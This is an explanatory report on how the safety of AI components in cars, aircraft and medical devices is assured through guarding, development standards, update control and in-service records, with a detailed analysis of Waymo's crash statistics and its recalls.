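Guarding remains practical where conventional software can check a result that only AI could find. For example, a model might propose an unusual way to reroute electricity after a fault, and an ordinary simulation could then calculate whether any line would overload. Engineers can also change the task to make guarding easier. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track, so it no longer needs sophisticated AI to recognise other road users. Similarly, a hospital could let a general-purpose model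 propose treatment but allow it to send only orders that a conventional program can check against fixed limits, though the hospital would lose some of the flexibility it bought the model for.

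## Evidence from the development process: standards, audits and control of changes

Regulators let an airliner carry passengers long before anyone can measure how often its software fails dangerously. They rely mainly on process evidence, meaning records of how engineers specified, built, checked and changed the software and how they monitor it in service. Nuclear, railway and medical regulators work in much the same way.

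A manufacturer can calculate a pump's failure rate by running a hundred pumps until they wear out. Conventional software instead fails when an input triggers a mistake that someone made in the requirements, the design or the code. Since no feasible test can show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough, safety standards concentrate on preventing mistakes and on having someone other than the author look for them. They require more of this work when the possible harm is worse.

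### One hazard, from first analysis to update

Suppose a company is building a driverless car with a top speed of 50 km/h for city streets. One hazard is that the car keeps going towards a person in its path. The table lists the steps that deal with this hazard and the evidence each step produces.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A log of hazards, with the causes and severity of each |
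| Safety requirement | A numbered requirement linked to the hazard, with the calculation behind it |
| Data requirement | The conditions the data must cover, with amounts and accuracy targets |
| Training | The versions of the data, labels, code and settings |
| Independent verification | Results for each condition, on data the developers have not used |
| Release | A signed decision that lists the exact versions, the operational design domain and the known defects |
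| Monitoring | Logs of failures, near misses and unfamiliar conditions |
| Change | A request, an analysis of what it affects, and the results of repeated tests |

The hazard analysis might list a missed detection, a wrong prediction of where the person will walk, and weak brakes as causes. The engineers then write a requirement for the whole car, for example that it must not hit anyone who comes into view at least 40 metres ahead. On a wet road, a car with the reaction times and braking assumed in the previous section needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h. That leaves 8 metres, which the car covers in about half a second, or five camera frames, so the detector has to report the person within five frames. The engineers might let it fail to do so in one encounter in 10,000 and rely on lidar to catch those failures.

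Somebody then has to check that the requirements deal with the hazard, a step called requirements validation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers have to repeat this step because a remedy can create new hazards. For example, a fire-suppression system that protects an aircraft's electronics can itself fail. For the car, a reviewer should notice that the requirement doesn't cover a child who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. The engineers might then lower the speed limit beside parked vehicles.

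For a learned detector, the next document describes the training data instead of how the detector works, as it would for ordinary software. The National Academies suggest collecting a trial set first and plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as the data grow. Suppose the detector fails in 1% of encounters and this rate halves with every tenfold increase in data. Reaching 0.01% would then take over four million times as much data. Designers benefit from learning this early, while they can still add a sensor or reduce the speed.

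The training record also has to cover the people who label the images, because they make mistakes. If an annotator overlooks a person in dark clothing and the detector overlooks the same person, a test based on those labels counts the detector as correct. The detector and its test then share a common-cause failure. The company can avoid this by staging some scenes, so that testers know where everyone stood.

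The verification team works out its own data requirements. If several teams do this independently and largely agree, the National Academies take that as a sign that the requirements are valid. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the catalogue has 20 conditions and the team tests each one to that standard, it needs about 600,000 encounters. The team can also change the background of some images to check that the detector responds to the person and not to the crossing.

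After release, the company looks for objects missing from the catalogue, such as a new type of scooter. It then has to collect images of the scooter, retrain the detector and perhaps change how the car plans its path. The National Academies call this an "outer loop" and consider it essential for any system that will encounter new objects.

The chain is harder to maintain when the detector is built on someone else's general-purpose model. As Bloomfield and Rushby observe, the developer of such a model usually doesn't know where customers will use it, so the customers have to do the hazard analysis. But they may never see the training record.

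### Assumptions behind the older standards

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, ISO 26262 adapts it to cars, and DO-178C covers aircraft software. All three require more rigorous work when the possible harm is greater. ISO 26262 assigns a grade based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. Failure to detect pedestrians in a driverless car gets the strictest grade, because no driver can prevent the accident. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that has no effect on safety. Level D has 26 objectives and level A has 71, of which 30 need an independent check.

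The standards depend on traceability. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers of aircraft software must connect its behaviour to documented requirements, show by testing that it meets each one, and examine what happens when equipment fails or a sensor delivers bad data. Tracing in both directions between requirements and code helps developers find required functions that are missing and functions in the code that no requirement covers.

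For example, a simple emergency system might be required to brake whenever the lidar reports an object within 24.4 metres. One line of code compares the distance with 24.4, so a reviewer can read that line and testers can try 24.3 and 24.5 metres. If the tests never run part of the program, either they miss a case or that code has no purpose.

A learned detector has no such line, and none of the millions of numbers in its network stands for "person in dark clothing". According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a joint committee of the two aerospace standards bodies, engineers can still trace the hazard to a requirement for the detector. But the training algorithm creates the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the detector is supposed to do.

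Code coverage, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, also loses its value. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so a few images may execute every line. Testers could reach full coverage without learning whether the network detects pedestrians at night. Tracing the software back to its requirements fails too, because nobody can list everything a network has learned that no requirement called for, such as using snow as a clue that an animal is a bear.

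Another gap in ISO 26262 is that it deals only with malfunctions, in which some part departs from its intended behaviour. A detector can miss a person even when the camera, computer and code all work as designed. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers can't show that AI complies with conventional good practice and will need other safety arguments. It adds that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI.

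### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers classify situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Meeting a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, for example, might begin as an unknown hazard, become a known one when a tester thinks of it, and stop being hazardous once the company has improved the car and tested it again. The standard gives companies a reason to search for unknown hazards, although nobody can count how many remain.

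ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in production vehicles. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit the effects of failures, and the evidence for a safety argument. UL 4600 and AMLAS overlap with it but mainly concern the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement to publish than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication.

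A more general document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI as part of a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A company that follows Winther and Fredriksen's advice would choose the conventional safety function. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing. The comment period for a draft of the part with examples closed in April 2026.

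In the traditional V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and its research partners proposed a W-shaped version for machine learning in aviation. In this version, engineers verify the trained model, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and then verify it again. The second check matters because the onboard computer may store numbers less precisely, which can change the output in borderline cases.

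EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that it expects evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain. This includes controls on how developers select and label data, robustness tests, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA would also require AI tools to be qualified if people rely on their output without checking it. For example, image-labelling software would need to be qualified unless someone independently verified all its labels.

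These rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation. Comments on that paper were due by 12 August.

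The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It considers black-box systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they make decisions. Taken literally, this position would exclude most neural networks from the cockpit, including any that proved safer than the equipment they replaced.

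Under the SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft guidelines, developers draw a boundary around the model and its data processing and treat everything inside as one unit. Conventional methods apply outside the boundary, and new requirements for data and training apply inside it. The 2025 draft allowed only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change during operation, and only for functions up to level C.

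At level C, a failure can reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, but it must not be likely to kill anyone. The usual limit for such failures is one per 100,000 hours. By the three-over-the-rate formula, supporting a claim that a component meets this limit takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with a hundred simulators running continuously. Developers could do this, whereas level A would take billions of hours. An AI component whose failure could kill as directly as failing to detect a pedestrian would be outside the draft's scope.

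The committee has worked on this problem since 2019. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Material on reinforcement learning is due in 2027.

All these documents are clearer about what developers must show than about how to show it. For example, developers must show that their data are representative, but it is less clear what the data should represent and how to measure this. EASA managed a research project called MLEAP to find methods for meeting this requirement and two others, that a model generalises to new inputs and that it is robust. The researchers identified some usable methods, but these are still far from being an accepted test with a pass mark.

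### Frozen software and updates

Once a regulator has approved an aircraft's software, that version stays fixed. To change it, the manufacturer analyses which requirements, code and tests the change affects, repeats the affected work and, for significant changes, obtains a new approval. EASA proposes treating learned components the same way. The model could learn only offline, and the manufacturer would install each new version through a controlled and documented process.

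Freezing a model preserves the evidence for it, but the conditions it operates in keep changing. A car's detector may become less reliable when a new type of scooter appears after it was trained. Retraining can fix this, but the car's past mileage then counts in full as evidence for the new version only if the assessor is certain that this version is no worse.

Manufacturers can update cars over the air within hours. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including EU members and Japan, a manufacturer must show that it has a sound process for managing updates and must check whether each update affects anything the authorities have approved. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before sending an update.

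Such rapid updates are useful when a fix is urgent, but they also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, paraphrases the company's initial explanation that it had validated the code in February and had released only data that night. A retrained neural network is also only data to the program that runs it, so the learned numbers can change completely while the code stays the same. The IET therefore recommends that companies apply configuration control to data, algorithm development and third-party code as well as to their own software.

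A staged release limits the damage a faulty update can do. Suppose a company has a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year, and it sends an update to 1% of them first. Those cars cover about 1.9 million miles in a week. If none of them had a reported crash, that would be enough, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, to compare their rate of reported crashes with that of human drivers. The same comparison for deaths would take nearly three years. A staged release is therefore good at catching a serious new defect but poor at showing that a rare one is absent. It also won't show whether an update has fixed a rare fault, and some robotaxi updates have failed to fix the fault they were meant to fix.

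### Approving a change in advance

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan for approval together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, gives a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

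For example, a company that sells software for reading mammograms might plan to retrain it for new makes of scanner. The protocol would specify which images to collect, who labels them, and how accurate the new version must be for each scanner and patient group. If the new version were not accurate enough, the company would keep selling the old one.

This lets the FDA judge a procedure once instead of every update, so the details of the procedure matter. Suppose a new version passes if its detection rate is no more than one percentage point below that of the version it replaces. A product that began at 90% could fall to 80% after ten updates that all passed. Comparing each version with the original prevents this.

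Test data also become less reliable with reuse. If developers study the cases a model failed, retrain it and test it again on the same images, the score will rise partly because they have fitted the model to the test. A protocol that allows many updates therefore needs a supply of fresh cases, or a separate team that tells the developers only whether the model passed.

### What to check again after retraining

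*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2026 interview with an engineer who had worked on autonomous underwater vehicles. The engineer described a team that gave one of these vehicles more autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a controlled setting, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency cut-off. The engineer blamed the skipped tests rather than the idea of autonomy.

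After retraining a pedestrian detector, a company should start by repeating the tests for every condition, since an average can hide new errors. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, but only 40 pedestrians are missed by both. The new version then misses 60 people the old one detected. If most of them use wheelchairs, the update has created a new hazard without changing the overall miss rate.

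The company also has to check whatever uses the detector's output. If the car brakes when the detector is at least 60% confident, that threshold suits the old model's confidence values but may not suit the new one's. Even fixing a bug in the detector can cause errors. Shaw describes software for measuring silicon wafers in chip factories, and notes that users of such components sometimes compensate for a bug they have discovered, then overcompensate once the developers fix it. Similarly, if the old detector placed people half a metre too far away, the planner's engineers may have subtracted half a metre. If that subtraction stayed in place after the detector was corrected, the car would brake too early.

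The runtime guard and the detectors that recognise unfamiliar objects or the edge of the design domain may also need new tests, especially if those detectors use the network's internal features. Engineers have to rerun any mathematical proofs about the network and test the converted model on the car's own computer for accuracy and speed. They should also revisit the hazard analysis if the retrained car will drive in new places or do new things.

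A company that changes the detector in a braking system doesn't need to recheck everything. The existing evidence for the brakes and the code that controls them can still be used if the commands they receive stay within the range already tested. A good trace helps a great deal because it shows which evidence depends on the detector. Without one, the company has to either repeat every check or guess which ones to repeat.

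### Does a good process make a safe product?

The best evidence that the development process works is the record of modern aircraft, which have had accidents because of faulty safety requirements but, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, none because of a failure to verify the software. They add that the verification methods are quite elementary, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis, and testing. These are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them.

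This is a strong record because airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year. If modern airliners have flown a billion hours without such an accident, the three-over-the-rate formula supports a rate below three per billion hours. No test before approval could have shown a rate nearly that low.

It is much harder to say how much of this success is due to the process, because airlines don't fly comparable aircraft with software developed without it. The same aircraft also have duplicated equipment, trained pilots and cautious designs, and their manufacturers learn from thorough accident investigations. Pilots have presumably recovered from some software faults that would otherwise have caused accidents. Perhaps 30 of the 71 objectives at level A provide nearly all the safety benefit, but nobody knows which ones.

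Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that her field has failed to work out systematically the relative merits of its assurance methods. She wants a catalogue that compares their costs, their coverage and the confidence they justify. Until something like it exists, standards writers have to rely largely on expert judgement to decide which steps to include.

A company can also produce all the records without understanding the hazard. Shaw retells an example from Nancy Leveson about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The system's engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought "controlled variables" meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the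 reactor overheated. An auditor could still have traced that requirement to the code and to a passed test.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar risk in AI. They find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns general good practice and lacks a full analysis of the hazards of a specific system. General good practice is worth having, but it doesn't show that a specific system is safe.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that aviation's process proves that verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. That is true of the aircraft as a whole, for which regulators set numerical limits. The claim goes too far for software, because DO-178C expressly avoids assigning a failure rate to a software level. Engineers who complete all 71 of the standard's objectives have earned a high degree of trust in their software, but they haven't measured its failure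 rate.

The link between process and failure rate is even weaker for learned components. If engineers train the same network twice on the same data, starting from different random numbers, the two development records will be almost identical, but the networks may miss different pedestrians. Any detector will make some mistakes, and only measurements can show how many and in which conditions. The SAE and EUROCAE committee seems to agree, since in its presentation it equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds.

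Readers still need process evidence to interpret those measurements. A miss rate of one in 10,000 means little if nobody knows which version the testers used, whether the test images were also in the training data, or who decided what counted as a miss. For a learned component, records of the data and tests are probably more useful than records of meetings and code reviews.

The aircraft record also suggests that problems are most likely to arise when validating requirements. With a learned detector, much of that work moves into choosing the data. If the data requirement omits a condition, the developers can follow every later step perfectly and still release a dangerous detector.

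### What interviewers and a regulator found

Standards help only if companies can and do follow them. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Most discussed using generative AI to write ordinary software, but one is an architect of driver-assistance systems with a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. This architect said that "we don't have the tools or methodologies to have assurance cases" and estimated that the methods are two to four steps behind deployment. The architect therefore plans to collect evidence over the next four or five software releases rather than for a single release. This plan is realistic about the time needed, but people will be using the earlier releases before the evidence is complete.

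A telecoms architect in the same study wants one AI system to generate code and a different one to generate the tests for it. Otherwise, the architect warned, "you test what you implemented and not what you should." This follows the principle of independent verification, although two AI systems trained on similar data may be less independent than two people.

These are individual opinions from a small sample that the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. They don't show how common such problems are.

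*Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* describes what Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, found across the offshore industry in 2025. Many developers had come from other fields and knew little about major accidents or the barriers that prevent them. Companies often assessed each AI system separately, without considering how it would work alongside other systems and people. In some cases, the companies' safety experts had too little contact with the developers. Many companies also relied on staff to watch the AI constantly and intervene when it failed, although research shows that people do this poorly.

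Havtil gives no counts, so these problems could affect a few projects or most of them. They all concern the earliest steps of the process, where somebody has to understand the hazard and the people involved, and none requires new research to fix. Havtil has told companies that its existing rules on risk and safety barriers also apply to AI.

The regulator, Havtil, had received no reports of AI incidents and had investigated none. This is not reassuring, because nobody had defined what counts as an AI incident and Havtil had found no systematic reporting within the companies.

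## Records of driverless cars in use: good averages and failures in particular conditions

Since 2021, companies that operate driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can calculate the cars' crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

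### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers is hard because companies and people report different things. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported. Dividing raw reports by miles would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

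In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the reports. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents because many were duplicates or updates. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description.

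For each of the remaining 736 crashes, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged 159 crashes, or 22%, to be at least possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, including 64 with nobody driving.

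Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles by then, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, which makes Waymo's 81% lower. Neither comparison includes freeways, where Waymo's cars didn't yet drive without a human driver.

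Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the method is probably biased against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a yes, and even for the crashes they were sure about, only 68% of the reports mentioned any police involvement.

The 81% reduction in injury crashes is biased in the other direction. It somewhat overstates how much better the cars drive, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. When the Waymo was empty, 81% of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when it had passengers. Exposing fewer people to harm still benefits the public, unless the empty cars add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

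### Four cities, by day and by night

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it means very little. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes largely from the human drivers, whose crash rate was nearly twice as high in Phoenix. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, against $1,000 in California, which would raise the Phoenix rate. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

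Waymo's cars had 41% of their crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn against treating these shares as measures of risk, because a taxi service may do more of its driving at night and nobody has published the mileage by lighting.

Their data allow a rough check. For every million miles driven, day and night combined, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark and human drivers had 1.09. Waymo's crash rate per mile driven in the dark would equal the human rate only if Waymo drove about half as large a share of its miles in the dark as people do, which seems unlikely for a service that runs all night. If the shares were equal, Waymo's crash rate would be 74% lower than the human rate in daylight and 52% lower in the dark.

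Fifty million miles of driving were too few to show much about the crash risk to people outside cars. The study includes only one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. For cyclists, the data are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 62% lower than human drivers' to almost four times as high.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times that distance. The company says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

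| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These miles also provide the missing data on people outside cars. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

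The benchmark covers only surface streets, so these figures can't show whether the cars are safer than people on freeways. It comes from police records, and Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common on dense central streets.

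Weighting by location seems to matter more than correcting for underreporting. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area. Underreporting explains only a small part of that difference. Weighting is reasonable, since a taxi in the city centre should be compared with other cars there, but it makes the exact percentage depend on a model of where crashes happen. The direction of the result is much more robust. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the insurance institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.49 for all its cities.

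In September 2026, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming that each prevented crash would have injured at least one person. That number is an estimate based on an uncertain benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 510.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Before releasing each version, Waymo claims in an assurance case that its cars are safe enough. It doesn't use these data to make that claim.

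### Too few miles to measure deaths

The figures for serious injury imply about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The estimate is rough because there are so few events, but the 95% interval for the reduction is still about 85% to 99%. The count could rise slightly because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the roads studied, counting every vehicle in each crash, regardless of fault. At that rate, human drivers would be in about one fatal crash every 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

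At the human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo had one or none, that would be good evidence that its rate is lower, but two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard.

The distance is also close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo's cars drove it with many software versions and two generations of the driving system. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely on city streets, where the same kinds of crash cause both. It is much weaker evidence of fewer deaths on freeways, where higher speeds make crashes more severe.

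### Stopping in the wrong place

All these rates count crashes whoever caused them. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into it from a different direction. Waymo wrote the descriptions, but the pattern fits the insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars very rarely rear-end other vehicles.

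When Waymo's cars did make a mistake, it was usually stopping where they shouldn't. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

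Stopping is normally a car's safe state, but here it created a hazard. Waymo's comparison excludes the crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is fair, but it leaves out the kind of harm that an overcautious car is likely to cause.

Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and was plausibly partly at fault. In January 2026, a car that had been travelling at 17 mph struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. Waymo says the car had braked to 6 mph when it hit the child, and that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA is examining whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously, given that children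 were arriving at school.

### Five recalls

A system can have a good average safety record and still fail repeatedly in one rare condition. Since December 2025, Waymo has recalled its cars five times for faults that appear only in particular conditions. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall means a software update or a limit on where they drive.

| Condition | Recall | Vehicles | Events listed | Remedy |
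|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop signals on | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded road with a higher speed limit | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April |
| Freeway construction zone | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software update, 16–29 June |
| Closed freeway lane | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
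| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update, mid-September to 6 November |

Almost none of these events caused a crash, so they barely affect the crash rates. They also tend to come in groups. Of the 13 construction-zone events, five happened on one day and seven on another. Because the cars in a fleet run the same software, several that reach the same closure can make the same mistake, which is a common-cause failure.

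A driverless car can detect a danger and still drive into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo restricted its cars the same day, but in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow.

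The hand-signal fault occurred because the car did not remember an officer's signal after losing sight of the officer. In May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car news site AutoSpies, gives this account, and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, gives the same cause more briefly. An offline test that scored each image separately could have missed the fault, because a detector is correct to report no officer in an image where the officer is hidden.

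### The school-bus update

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars generally stopped, but some set off again too early. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a change in a different part of the software.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no known trouble of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different component, which predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a bus as being in the way, and the car moved.

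Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company finished installing a fix by 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. Waymo decided on the formal recall on 2 December.

Violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 by 5 December and that, according to a spokesperson, the twentieth came after Waymo had announced the repair. The NTSB describes another on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all. Audacy reports that a further case, on 25 March, became part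 of the same investigation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It noted that most of the incidents had happened after the repair (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the violations have stopped, because the first case, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation either.

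The January case suggests one reason why the remedy fell short. The hazard was that a car might pass a stopped bus while children were crossing. Waymo had fixed one cause, a bug that made the software treat the car as blocking the bus, but there was at least one other, a remote assistant who gave the wrong answer. A test for the original bug could therefore have passed while the hazard remained.

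A rough check of a fix like this takes much less time than a thorough one. Before and during the update, citations came about once every four days, so by the three-over-the-rate formula, two weeks without one would have been good evidence that the fix had helped. Showing that it had removed 99% of the problem would take a fleet of the same size about three and a half years. Waymo could learn more from its own recordings, which include encounters that no police officer or bus camera saw.

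Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, so we can't compare them with human drivers on this point. Five other vehicles did the same thing in the January case, so the human rate isn't zero.

### A year on the freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, said freeway driving is easy to learn but very hard to master. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, said that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity there can differ from those on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

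Construction and police activity then caused failures. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars receive information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

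Waymo stopped freeway driving again and made more extensive changes than before. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November, despite any changes Waymo had made since then.

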